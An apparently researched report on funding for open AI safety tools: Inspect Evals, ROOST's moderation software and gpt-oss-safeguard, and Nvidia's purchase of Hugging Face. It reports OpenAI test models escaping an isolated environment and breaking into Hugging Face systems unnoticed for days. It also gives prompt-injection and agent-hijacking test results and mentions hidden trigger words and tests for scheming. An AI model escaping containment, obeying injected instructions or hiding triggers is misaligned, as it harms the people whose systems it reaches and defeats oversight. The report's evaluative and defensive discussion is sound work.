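At the new rate, the project would cost about £360,000 a year. That isn't much for a tool that several important organisations use, but the free-rider problem applies here too. Arcadia Impact named METR, the research organisation RAND and CAISI as users, but mentioned a contract only with the Institute. Charitable donors covered about two-fifths of the three-month budget for a tool that governments use in their own safety testing. They had good reason to help, since the project needed the money quickly, but a government that expects donors to pay has less reason to budget for maintenance itself.

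### A developer paid one month at a time

Anthony Duong, a programmer who had maintained other tools for AI safety research, sought funding through Manifund to work full-time on Inspect and Inspect Evals. He estimated that an equivalent industry job would pay about $15,000 a month. Hobbhahn gave $10,000 for the first month and another $10,000 after it went well, while they looked for longer-term funding.

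The longer-term money didn't arrive in time. Duong reported working for seven months, the last five unpaid, and asked for a third $10,000 grant. The two earlier grants come to less than $2,900 a month over the seven months.

In that time the projects accepted 56 of Duong's contributions, including 28 to Inspect itself and 25 to Inspect Evals. Meridian Labs also based parts of two of its own packages on Duong's work. The grant was successful by any normal standard, but it still left Duong without an income. Paying by the month made sense for the first month or two, when Hobbhahn couldn't know how well the work would go. After that, monthly payment mostly moved the risk from the funder to Duong.

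### The move to Generality Labs

The $50,000 paid for one autumn of work. Some time after February 2026, Jay Bailey, who leads the technical side of Inspect Evals, replied to *Fit testing AI benchmarking*, a blog post by a contributor named Declan. Bailey wrote that the team was restructuring and wasn't sure whether it would hire anyone, and that Arcadia Impact was still running the project under contract to the Institute.

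By November another organisation had taken over maintenance. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the package page for the 23 November release, lists the maintainer as Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for assessing the risks of advanced AI. A nonprofit set up for this work may find it easier to raise money from several funders, but the page doesn't list any, so the change of maintainer isn't evidence that the funding has become more secure.

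### A register instead of a shared collection

On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests. Contributors now keep new tests in their own repositories and add them to a public register. Each entry is a short file that points to one exact version of the code, and users download the test from its author.

The maintainers gave two reasons in Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. Tests in a single package have to share supporting software, so an update that one test needs can break another. Thorough checks also took so much work that they discouraged contributors, and the team couldn't keep doing them as the collection grew. The maintainers didn't mention money. A larger team could have done more of the checks, but it wouldn't have solved the software conflicts, which get worse with every test added to the package.

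The change makes it easier to share a test. Software checks that the repository is public, that the exact version exists and that the entry isn't a duplicate. Anthropic's Claude then reads the code to see whether it matches its description and whether it does anything malicious. A maintainer can overrule Claude. The old quality standards are now only advice, and Inspect Evals plans to show users how well each test meets them.

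A listing, however, proves much less than acceptance used to. Claude can confirm that a test has questions and a scoring rule, but nobody has to show that its scores match the original paper's. Maintaining the test is also the author's job again. When Arcadia Impact asked for money in 2025, it argued that without Inspect Evals people would have to rely on researchers' unmaintained code. The register makes such code easier to find and install, but its authors don't have to fix it, and the test becomes unavailable if they delete the repository.

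Still, the old system didn't guarantee that anyone could check a published result. In *What Does an Evaluation License?* (August 2026), Qin and Tong tried to reconstruct a past claim about each of 124 tests in the collection from the available evidence. They succeeded for only 14. The other 110 lacked evidence such as the models' individual results or an AI judge's decisions.

The 110 tests were not necessarily broken. Most could probably run well on a new model, but a new run can't show whether an old score was right. The standard was also strict, because the evidence had to be explicitly tied to the claim.

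AgentDojo, one of the tests Qin and Tong could reconstruct, measures how often an attacker can hijack an AI agent. By the published method, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o-mini. Qin and Tong recounted the same results by another method, whose suitability they considered disputed, and got 32.0% and 19.7%, which made GPT-4o-mini look safer than Gemini 2.0. Claude 3.5 was the safest of the three by both methods. With the full results, a reader can see that second place depends on the counting method. The register pins the version of the code but doesn't require authors to publish their logs, so it won't ensure that readers can make this check.

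### Only approved contributors may change the code

According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, the maintainers still welcomed fixes to existing tests in May. By the November release, they accepted code only from contributors they had approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it. People can still add tests to the register.

The maintainers gave no reason when they announced this rule, and their reasons for the register don't explain it. A likely reason is the flood of AI-written contributions that has hit curl and other projects. In January, the drawing-software project tldraw began closing all outside contributions for a similar reason, as Ruiz (2026) explained in *Stay away from my trash!*.

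But the May guide for Inspect Evals encouraged contributors to use coding agents, as long as a person reviewed and tested the result and personally wrote any replies to the maintainers. The new rule may have less to do with opposition to AI-written code than with security, or with a small team deciding that it would rather write fixes than review them.

Whatever the reason, asking for logs is a sensible way to use outsiders' help. A log shows what the model did and where the test went wrong, so a maintainer can judge how serious the fault is without first checking a stranger's code. It also makes an invented bug harder to pass off as real. But the maintainers have to write the fix themselves, even when the person who reported the fault has already fixed it.

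The rule also makes it harder for newcomers to join. Fisher went from volunteer to senior engineer by contributing code, and the cohorts were partly meant to train people. A volunteer starting today would first have to get approval or build up a record with tests of their own. Caution about whose code to accept is understandable after the XZ Utils attack, though the attacker would probably have qualified for approval.

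### Whether public tests help the wrong people

Declan's own contribution was MORU Bench, a test of how models reason about moral questions when the right answer is uncertain. Getting it accepted took less than three weeks. Some AI safety researchers had told Declan that most tests do more to advance AI's capabilities than to make it safe. For example, a developer who can measure a model's skill at advanced maths can train the model to improve its score.

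Bailey partly agreed, but replied that anyone publishing a test should first ask whether they would be happy for AI companies to train on it. They might not be for a test of advanced maths, but they might be for one of moral reasoning, because a model that improves at that test may also behave better.

This is a useful question, but it doesn't address leaked test questions, which had already distorted results on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A model trained on the published moral questions could score well without reasoning any better about new ones. For a safety test, this could be worse than having no test, since the score would be falsely reassuring.

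Most of the tests in Inspect Evals were public before anyone ported them, so the project adds less to this risk than it might seem. But it does make the tests easier to run. A developer can run one repeatedly during training with a single command, and people trying to find out whether the resulting model is dangerous can use the same command.

Keeping some questions private is a better defence. LatchBio, the company behind scBench, has published 30 problems and held back 364. Outsiders can see how the test works from the public problems, and the hidden ones can show whether a model has memorised those answers. But Inspect Evals users can't run the hidden part, so they have to rely on LatchBio for those results. Abbas and colleagues wanted a trusted central system that would let researchers test models on private questions without leaking them, but somebody would have to pay to run it.

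## ROOST, a nonprofit paid to build open safety tools

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that makes free software for moderating what people post online and what AI models write. It launched in February 2025 with about $28 million, enough to hire staff and plan years ahead. Inspect Evals, by contrast, had to appeal for $50,000 to get through one autumn. ROOST has released two working tools and helped OpenAI publish a model that applies a platform's written rules. It is less clear how many platforms use them, or who will pay when ROOST's initial funding runs out.

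### Why platforms kept building the same tools

A site that lets people post text or pictures needs a way to find abuse, show it to a reviewer and act on the reviewer's decision. Some companies used to buy this from the startup Smyte. Twitter acquired Smyte in 2018 and cut off its customers 30 minutes after announcing the deal, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025). Discord, a chat service and Smyte customer, then had to build its own tools from scratch.

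Clint Smith, Discord's chief legal officer, told Platformer that Snap, Reddit and other companies had already built what Discord needed, but each had kept its version private. Engineers who changed jobs often rebuilt the same tool. Small companies, unlike large ones, often can't afford this duplication. *Launching ROOST*, by the nonprofit's president, Camille François, quotes the social network Bluesky's estimate that matching the big platforms takes "hundreds of tools and millions of dollars". The free-rider problem helps explain why nobody had built a shared set of tools.

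### Who founded ROOST and what the $28 million counts

Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics incubated ROOST, which launched on 10 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its founding partners include the technology companies Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox. The others are former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the Knight Foundation, AI Collaborative, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Project Liberty Institute.

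François lists Hugging Face, Mozilla, Microsoft and Bluesky in a second, larger group of "launch partners", but a later article on ROOST's site calls Hugging Face a founding member. The distinction matters because ROOST says its initial funding came from the founding partners. Hugging Face's known contributions are in kind. It hosts models, and its staff have helped with events and research.

ROOST has given three figures for its funding. Its launch press release (ROOST, 2025) put it at more than $27 million "for its first four years of operations". François's letter about the launch rounded this to $28 million. In June 2025 ROOST reported $28.5 million in "funding and in-kind contributions from founding partners".

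None of these announcements separates cash from in-kind support. The $1.5 million gap between the lowest and highest figures isn't a reliable estimate of the in-kind share, because the lower figure may also include in-kind gifts and more money may have arrived by June. Spread over four years, $27 million is about $6.75 million a year, roughly 14 times what three full-time staff at Inspect Evals would have cost. If much of the $27 million is software or staff time, ROOST has less to spend on its own priorities.

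### What ROOST has released

ROOST's best-known tool, Coop, began as a moderation service sold by a startup called Cove to companies including Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. ROOST acquired Cove's technology in July 2025 with money from philanthropic donors, according to its *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). Cove had always run the software for its customers, so ROOST spent several months rebuilding it for organisations to run themselves. It released a first version in February 2026 and version 1.0 on 9 June.

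When someone or something flags a post, Coop queues it, shows a reviewer the context, carries out the decision and keeps a record. Platforms can write rules to handle some cases automatically. Coop can also compare images with known child sexual abuse material and send reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such material. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* describes it as the first free system to handle review and reporting from end to end.

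Discord donated ROOST's other main tool, Osprey, which looks for suspicious patterns of activity, such as hundreds of new accounts posting the same link. ROOST reports that Osprey processes more than 50 million events a day in production. Discord, Bluesky and the messaging network Matrix use it, according to ROOST's *Safety for Everyone*. Its use by Bluesky and Matrix is better evidence of adoption, since Discord built the tool for itself. Osprey and Coop still worked separately when Coop 1.0 came out.

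The fullest account of Coop in use is ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026), about a messaging app whose users include children. It reports that Kyodo runs Coop for six reviewers at $260 a month, 60% less than the alternatives. That amount covers servers but not reviewers or engineers. In one week Kyodo handled about 5,600 cases, 99 of them automatically because they matched known chatbots. If the six reviewers handled the rest by hand, each had about 2.6 minutes per case in a 40-hour week.

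Kyodo also sent NCMEC 19 reports in under two weeks. ROOST says these threats would otherwise have gone undetected, but it doesn't say how many reports Kyodo sent in any earlier two-week period, and Kyodo had already been filing them by hand. ROOST's account of the time saved is more convincing, and Kyodo's chief executive called the old process "absolutely horrible".

Another Coop user, which ROOST doesn't name, has tens of millions of users and estimated that it had cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95%. ROOST's public description of Coop lists Kyodo, Notion and Musubi as production users. Notion was already a Cove customer and Musubi sells a hosted version of Coop, so only Kyodo is clearly a new, independent user. The list probably misses some users, because anyone can run Coop without telling ROOST.

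### A model that reads the platform's own rules

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies text according to a policy the user supplies. It comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b, and anyone can download either from Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts it with older classifiers, which learn from thousands of posts that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. An older classifier isn't given the written rules, so changing a rule means retraining it. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a platform can edit the policy instead.

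ROOST and OpenAI wrote a guide together, OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. A games forum's policy on cheating might look like this:

```text
INSTRUCTIONS
Return 1 if the post breaks this policy and 0 if it does not.
Name the rule that applies and give a one-sentence reason.
```

DEFINITIONS
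Cheat: software that gives a player an advantage the game forbids.

VIOLATES (1)
C1: Offers, sells or links to a cheat.
C2: Tells players how to use a cheat or avoid detection.

SAFE (0)
S1: Complains about cheating or reports a cheater.
S2: Discusses in general how games detect cheats.

EXAMPLES
"Message me for a working aimbot." = 1 (C1)
"Half this lobby is cheating." = 0 (S1)
```

Suppose someone posts, "The new scanner only runs when a match starts, so switch yours on after round one." The post doesn't contain the word "cheat", so a simple keyword filter would probably miss it. The model has to work out what "yours" refers to, then decide between C2 and S2. The post mentions how detection works, but its purpose is to help players avoid it, so a correct answer would be:

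```json
{
  "violation": 1,
  "policy_category": "C2",
  "rationale": "Tells players when to turn on a cheat so the scanner misses it."
}
```

If the forum decides to allow such tips, it can delete "or avoid detection" from C2 and add the tips to the safe list. The model then applies the new rule to the next post it reads. A real policy would need more detail. The guide suggests four to six examples and a length of 400 to 600 tokens, which are words or parts of words.

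### How accurate the model is

The technical report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), covers three tests of classification. The hardest gives the model several policies at once and counts its answer as correct only if it is right on all of them. The other two use F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are really harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the model flags):

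$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model that catches 80 of 100 harmful posts and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones has an F1 of 80%.

| Model | Right on all policies | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
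| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The first column understates how often a model is right on a single policy. A model with an 86% chance of being right on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so nobody can work out the actual rate for a single one. The guide warns that adding policies lowers accuracy slightly.

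The table also shows that OpenAI kept a better model for itself, at least on the hardest test. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* described the release as a moderation model "currently used" in major products. OpenAI describes it more modestly, as an open version of the approach behind Safety Reasoner.

OpenAI lists two main limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate, and the model is slow and takes a lot of computing. Safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computing in some of OpenAI's own launches. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content a reasoning model reviews, and advises others to do the same. But the model can't catch harmful posts that the classifier misses. If the classifier sends the model 90 of every 100 harmful posts and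 the model catches 80% of those, the platform catches only 72.

The model's written reasoning can also contain invented material, including language that doesn't match the policy. A moderator who relies on that reasoning could give a user the wrong reason for removing a post.

In one test, a user's message tried to make the model write "access granted" against the operator's instructions. The 20b safeguard model resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary gpt-oss-20b. This weakness deserves more attention than OpenAI gives it, because people can put instructions to the model in the posts it judges. OpenAI considers resistance to such messages less important here because users shouldn't be chatting with a safeguard model.

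Outside tests also found that fixed-policy classifiers performed better. In *BELLS-O* (2026), the 20b version of gpt-oss-safeguard detected between 71% and 99% of harmful AI outputs, depending on the category. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, in its strict mode, detected more in 10 of 11 categories, but detection rates don't show how many harmless outputs each model flagged. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) report that their classifier beat both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard by more than 10 F1 points while using at most half the computing. They built both the classifier and the test around their company's policy, which probably helped. Neither rival takes a written policy, so neither could enforce the games forum's rules without retraining.

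### The model community and the hackathon

ROOST launched its Model Community, a public GitHub repository and discussion group, on the day OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard. People who moderate platforms can use the community to compare open safety models and give feedback to the developers. The community added models from Roblox, Mistral, Zentropi and Musubi during 2026.

On 8 December 2025, ROOST, Hugging Face and OpenAI held a one-day hackathon in San Francisco for 75 people. *Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, describes several of the projects. One team gave gpt-oss-safeguard controversial statements without any policy to see which ones it would approve of. Another tested policies in languages other than English for humanitarian work, and a third built an assistant for handling users' appeals. OpenAI offered selected participants up to $50,000 in credits for its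 paid services.

The teams left code and test results on GitHub for others to build on. That is useful, but a one-day prototype needs a maintainer before a platform can depend on it, and the credits paid for computing rather than people's time. By then gpt-oss-safeguard was getting over 40,000 downloads a month. A simple detector of explicit images from FalconsAI was getting 90.5 million, which suggests that most demand is for small models that do one job cheaply. (Automated systems can download a model many times, so these aren't counts of users.)

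The community has since produced more practical help. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduced a free guide to choosing a model by its accuracy on the platform's policy, its cost and other factors. Later that month, ROOST and Musubi ran a workshop where people could try their rules on several models without installing anything.

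### An open model with closed policies

Giada Pistilli and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee of Hugging Face welcomed gpt-oss-safeguard but pointed out that OpenAI had not published the policies and examples behind its own safety systems. In Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025), they argued that transparency had reached "the technical layer, but not yet the normative one", meaning that anyone can inspect the tool but not the rules OpenAI uses to decide what its products may say. They called for shared definitions of risk, public registries of safeguards and a say for people outside the companies.

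ROOST's answer is "bring your own policy". Platforms can write their own rules rather than accept OpenAI's, and change them whenever they like. This works well for a platform with experienced policy staff, but it is less helpful to a small forum that has never written a detailed policy and would benefit from seeing a tested one.

Evidence from Bluesky suggests that detail helps models moderate. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models increasingly detailed versions of Bluesky's policy. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow either, so the researchers instead used rules from Hive, a company whose software labels some of Bluesky's content.

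OpenAI may have a good reason to withhold some details, since people could use them to get around its safeguards. But it could publish its definitions and some ordinary examples without listing every sign it looks for. ROOST has begun to fill the gap itself. Its workshop *Does a model follow your rules?* (2026) offered ready-made policies to people who didn't have their own.

OpenAI was more open about a newer tool, a classifier for child sexual abuse images that it released in November 2026. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the tool came with the first model card for any such classifier. The card lists weaker results on images of the youngest children. Staff from ROOST and Hugging Face had campaigned for such cards. Coop also displays a card for every outside detection tool it connects to, and leaves fields empty if the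 tool's maker hasn't supplied the information. People choosing a tool can then see that documentation is missing, which they often wouldn't notice if a model on a hub had no card.

### Whether small platforms can use the tools

A month after the launch, Khan (2025) raised practical doubts in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*. The article appeared in Tech Policy Press, which, like ROOST, has received money from the Knight Foundation. Khan warned that platforms might struggle to fit the tools into their existing systems, that small developers and nonprofits might lack the staff to adapt them, and that heavy customisation could leave platforms with incompatible versions. Meta, Reddit and Snap were also not listed as partners, which could make it harder to set common standards.

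Kyodo's experience supports the first two doubts. Its engineers struggled to install Coop because the documentation was incomplete, and they needed help with errors and excessive storage use. ROOST's community helped them, and Kyodo's chief executive said one reported problem was fixed within two days. ROOST has since rewritten the documentation and simplified installation. Teams that can't run the software themselves can pay Musubi for a hosted version.

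These are good answers for a company with at least a few engineers. A volunteer-run forum may not be able to run several databases or pay someone else to do it, even if the software is free. ROOST can also give personal help more easily to a handful of early users than to thousands of platforms. As for the missing companies, Coop can connect to Meta's open-source tool for matching known images, but that doesn't mean Meta has adopted Coop.

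### What the money bought and what comes next

Volunteers would have had trouble buying Cove, though they could have written much of Coop's code. The donors paid for the acquisition "before there was anything to show", as ROOST put it. The initial funding also let ROOST hire people for work that volunteers rarely finish quickly, such as turning a company's private service into software that others can install. More than 50 people have since built on that paid work by contributing code, documentation, bug reports or reviews to Coop.

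ROOST's $28 million budget did not pay for all the work behind the tools it distributes, and would not have been enough to build them all from scratch. Discord's engineers had already built Osprey, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard. ROOST contributed testing, documentation and a home for the projects, which is valuable because companies can release code and then neglect it.

Google and OpenAI helped pay for ROOST and also supply detection tools that Coop connects to. Platforms don't have to use these tools. In November 2026, ROOST began studying the accuracy of tools that detect child sexual abuse material. Publishing a poor result for a funder's product would be strong evidence of ROOST's independence.

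Little is public about ROOST's income since the first grants. If the launch money lasts the planned four years, it will run out in early 2029. In the posts it had listed by mid-November 2026, ROOST announced partners, models and board members, but no second round of funding. ROOST is a US public charity and gives Coop away, so it will probably need more donations. Its tax filings should eventually show how much it has raised and spent.

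ROOST warns in its project roadmap that some advanced features "depend on sustained resourcing and team growth". Existing features need money too. If NCMEC changed its reporting system and nobody updated Coop, Kyodo's reviewers would have to go back to filing reports by hand.

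## The Nvidia deal and company money for open safety work

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into some of Hugging Face's internal systems. Nvidia and dozens of other companies then formed an alliance to build open security tools, and less than two months after the break-in, Hugging Face agreed to sell itself to Nvidia for $12.93 billion. Open safety work now has much richer backers than the volunteers and small nonprofits who have done a lot of it so far. But most of the new promises come without a budget, and the Hub's users would have trouble enforcing those that Nvidia has made to them.

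### The July break-in

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the models had escaped an isolated test environment and that OpenAI's staff didn't notice for several days. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

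The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and its published software was clean. This finding mattered most to users because a hidden change to a popular model could have spread to thousands of derivatives. At the time of the disclosure, Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data.

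Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also hired outside investigators, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens.

Staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to work out what had happened. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own computers. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days, and the logs never left the company's systems.

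Retellings of the incident give the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, a larger role than Hugging Face did. Perrigo writes that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only by using the model, and Nvidia credits the model with helping to contain it. Hugging Face wrote that its regular monitoring detected the intrusion and that GLM-5.2 helped with the analysis afterwards. It also wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

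That advice is sound, but the incident is weaker evidence that defenders need open models. Commercial providers could prevent refusals by approving security teams in advance. It would be harder for them to match the other benefit of using an open model, that Hugging Face didn't have to send stolen credentials to another company.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July to develop and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. The founding statement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, listed more than 120 partners by October, including Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Mozilla. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing at the launch, as TechRadar's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* pointed out, and they weren't on the October list either.

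The statement describes several contributions from members:

- Nvidia published NOOA, a research framework meant to make AI agents easier to test and audit.
- Microsoft has MDASH, in which several AI agents look for software bugs and debate whether they are real.
- HPE contributes to SPIFFE and SPIRE, which let a computer system verify the identity of an agent or service.
- IBM and Red Hat offer Lightwell, which supplies digitally signed patches for open-source software.
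- SpaceXAI published the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, and plans to release the weights of its Grok models.
- Hugging Face has given safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation.

These tools are useful, but some had nothing to do with the alliance. Hugging Face handed over safetensors in March, four months before the alliance existed, and SPIFFE is several years old.

The statement doesn't mention a budget, staff or a timetable. It urges companies and governments to invest in shared datasets, evaluation frameworks and attack simulators, but doesn't commit the members to pay for any. By contrast, the seven companies that supported open-source maintainers in March announced $12.5 million in funding. As of December, the alliance's clearest results are still the tools that members brought to it, most of which they would probably have released anyway.

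The alliance also has a political purpose. Three days before the launch, many of the same companies published a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. In its founding statement, the alliance asks policymakers to treat such models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* gives the Linux Foundation's more technical reason for joining, that the software around a model largely determines how an agent behaves and should be open to inspection.

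Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded that he wouldn't support a ban either. He wanted the government to test every model above a certain level of ability, open or closed, before release. The alliance could have partly addressed this concern by offering to pay for independent tests of its members' open models.

Thinking Machines Lab, one of the members, has shown what such tests might involve. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company gave four outside organisations early access to its Inkling models before releasing the weights. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and hacking risks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models itself to find out how dangerous someone else could make them.

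It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add much risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This is a reasonable test for a single release, but if everyone uses it, each new model can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass, because the last one has become part of the comparison.

### The Base Labs partnership

In September, Hugging Face joined a smaller partnership on open-weight safety with Base Labs and Goodfire. Base Labs is the research arm of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for customers. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models.

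Base Labs had already described its plans in *Our research agenda*. It wants to build a "safety stack" for open models because many organisations don't trust these models enough to use them. The stack would deal with problems such as censorship and trigger words, which change a model's behaviour when they appear in a request. Base Labs would also train models to follow a written set of values "more aligned with American open-source".

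Hidden triggers are a good target for a partnership with Goodfire, since ordinary tests may never include the trigger word. But the agenda is mostly about making models trustworthy for the companies that deploy them. It doesn't cover how to stop someone from deliberately removing a model's safeguards, which is the harder problem with open weights. The plan to instil American values also needs more detail, because users in other countries may see it as replacing one government's preferences with another's.

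In Base Labs' *A note from the lab*, the founders promise to publish all their results, including negative ones. That could be valuable because if a method removes nine hidden triggers and misses a tenth, a company that sells hosting for the model has a reason to report only the nine. Neither document includes a budget or deadline for the safety work or describes a finished version of the safety stack.

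### Why Hugging Face agreed to sell

Nvidia announced on 3 September that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face. Estrada (2026) calculated that the price was roughly 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue, which was about $150 million. Hugging Face wasn't in obvious trouble, since Fortune (2026) described it as close to profitable and investors had valued it at $4.5 billion in 2023.

*It's official* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had also turned down $500 million from Nvidia before, because it wanted to stay independent. According to Fortune, it didn't want a single dominant investor.

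On a call with journalists, Delangue gave his reasons for changing course. The analyst Zeus Kerravala described the call in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (2026). Delangue wants the Hub to grow from 18 million users to 100 million "in the next few years", and said Nvidia's resources would let the company plan for the next ten. He also argued that power in AI is concentrating in companies that sell access to closed models, and that an open hub counteracts this. Huang says Delangue approached him about the sale.

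The argument about growth is straightforward, but the argument about concentration is harder to accept because Hugging Face is selling to the world's most valuable company. That argument makes sense only if closed AI developers are the bigger threat and Nvidia leaves the Hub open.

Most of the money in the Nvidia deal goes to Hugging Face's shareholders rather than to the Hub, although Kerravala writes that the tools around open models are "about to get $13 billion of attention". Shareholders receive about $11.9 billion, and up to $1 billion is equity to keep employees from leaving, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing. Nvidia hasn't said how much it will spend on the Hub after the acquisition.

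The sale isn't complete. In late October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. The department has been investigating Nvidia's business practices for years, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). The inquiry may not lead to an attempt to stop the sale. As of 4 December, the companies still aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

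### What Nvidia has promised

Huang's announcement contains most of the public promises. The table sets each one beside a decision that it would still leave to Nvidia.

| Promise | What it should prevent | What Nvidia could still decide |
|---|---|---|
| The Hub will support open models "from every model builder" | Shutting out a competitor's models | Which models come first in search results |
| Users won't need Nvidia's computing | Forcing users to buy or rent Nvidia chips | Which chips are the default option |
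| The Hub will keep supporting many clouds and types of chip | Dropping support for rival hardware | Which hardware gets new features first |
| Developers can choose their software and hosting provider | Making everyone use Nvidia's services | How prominently the Hub displays each provider |
| Nvidia "can help improve" safety and model evaluation | Nothing specific | How much to spend, and on which tests |

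The first four promises are fairly clear, and a user who could no longer run models on another company's chips would notice quickly. But Huang says only that Nvidia's computing won't be required, which is weaker than saying the Hub won't favour it. EconoTimes describes a stronger commitment not to prioritise Nvidia's hardware over competitors'.

The difference matters because many people accept defaults, as they did with safetensors. If the Hub offered ten ways to run a model and preselected Nvidia's, many users would never look at the other nine.

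Search ranking could have the same effect on safety tools. Suppose a small forum searches the Hub for a model to moderate its posts and finds 40, with Nvidia's listed first and the most accurate one 23rd. The forum picks Nvidia's. This could happen even if Nvidia kept every promise in the table.

The announcement doesn't cover the rules for removing models either. Hugging Face has applied those rules unevenly, and Nvidia could improve on that record or change the rules to suit itself. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) reports that the founders and their team will stay and intend to run the platform independently. Huang's announcement doesn't guarantee that the team will control Hub policy, which Kerravala lists among the things to watch.

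Huang also doesn't promise any money for safety work outside the company. Hugging Face has helped fund EleutherAI, hosted the EvalEval Coalition's research and lent staff to events with ROOST. It could stop any of this without breaking Nvidia's promises.

Nvidia's promises also depend on who runs the company. According to EconoTimes, Huang left the chief executive's job on 12 November and returned on 1 December, so someone else ran it for almost three weeks. Delangue said the changes at Nvidia hadn't derailed the plan.

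### What a rich owner could pay for

The best argument for the sale is that the Hub has become too important for a company as small as Hugging Face to run. The company had about 250 employees, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face built a $4.5 billion empire on free AI models*, and serves millions of people for free. Kerravala calls this a "structural problem", because storage, security scanning and evaluation are expensive and the number of models keeps growing.

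The break-in supports this argument. Afterwards, Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees, not counting cover for holidays and sick leave. A specialist team for each kind of threat would take many more people. Nick Patience, an analyst quoted by CIO Dive, expects the sale to bring more resources for security and better tools for evaluating models.

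More money would also improve moderation. Fifty extra moderators at $200,000 each, including overheads, would cost $10 million a year, which is about 7% of Hugging Face's revenue but less than 0.1% of what Nvidia is paying for the company. Nvidia could also restart something like the Open LLM Leaderboard, and it has plenty of chips to run it.

However, a lack of money doesn't seem to explain the Hub's worst moderation failures, which would have cost little to fix. A richer owner can hire more moderators, but it also has to be willing to remove harmful models despite complaints.

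Nvidia's incentives are mixed. As Kerravala points out, it doesn't need any particular model to win, because it makes money when people train and run many different ones. It therefore has good reason to keep competitors' models on the Hub but less reason to remove dangerous ones, although businesses may avoid a hub they don't trust. In its filing, Nvidia also warns investors that governments could restrict open models and affect the platform, so as the Hub's new owner it would have a direct financial interest in opposing such rules.

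### Why Nvidia's own models are a problem

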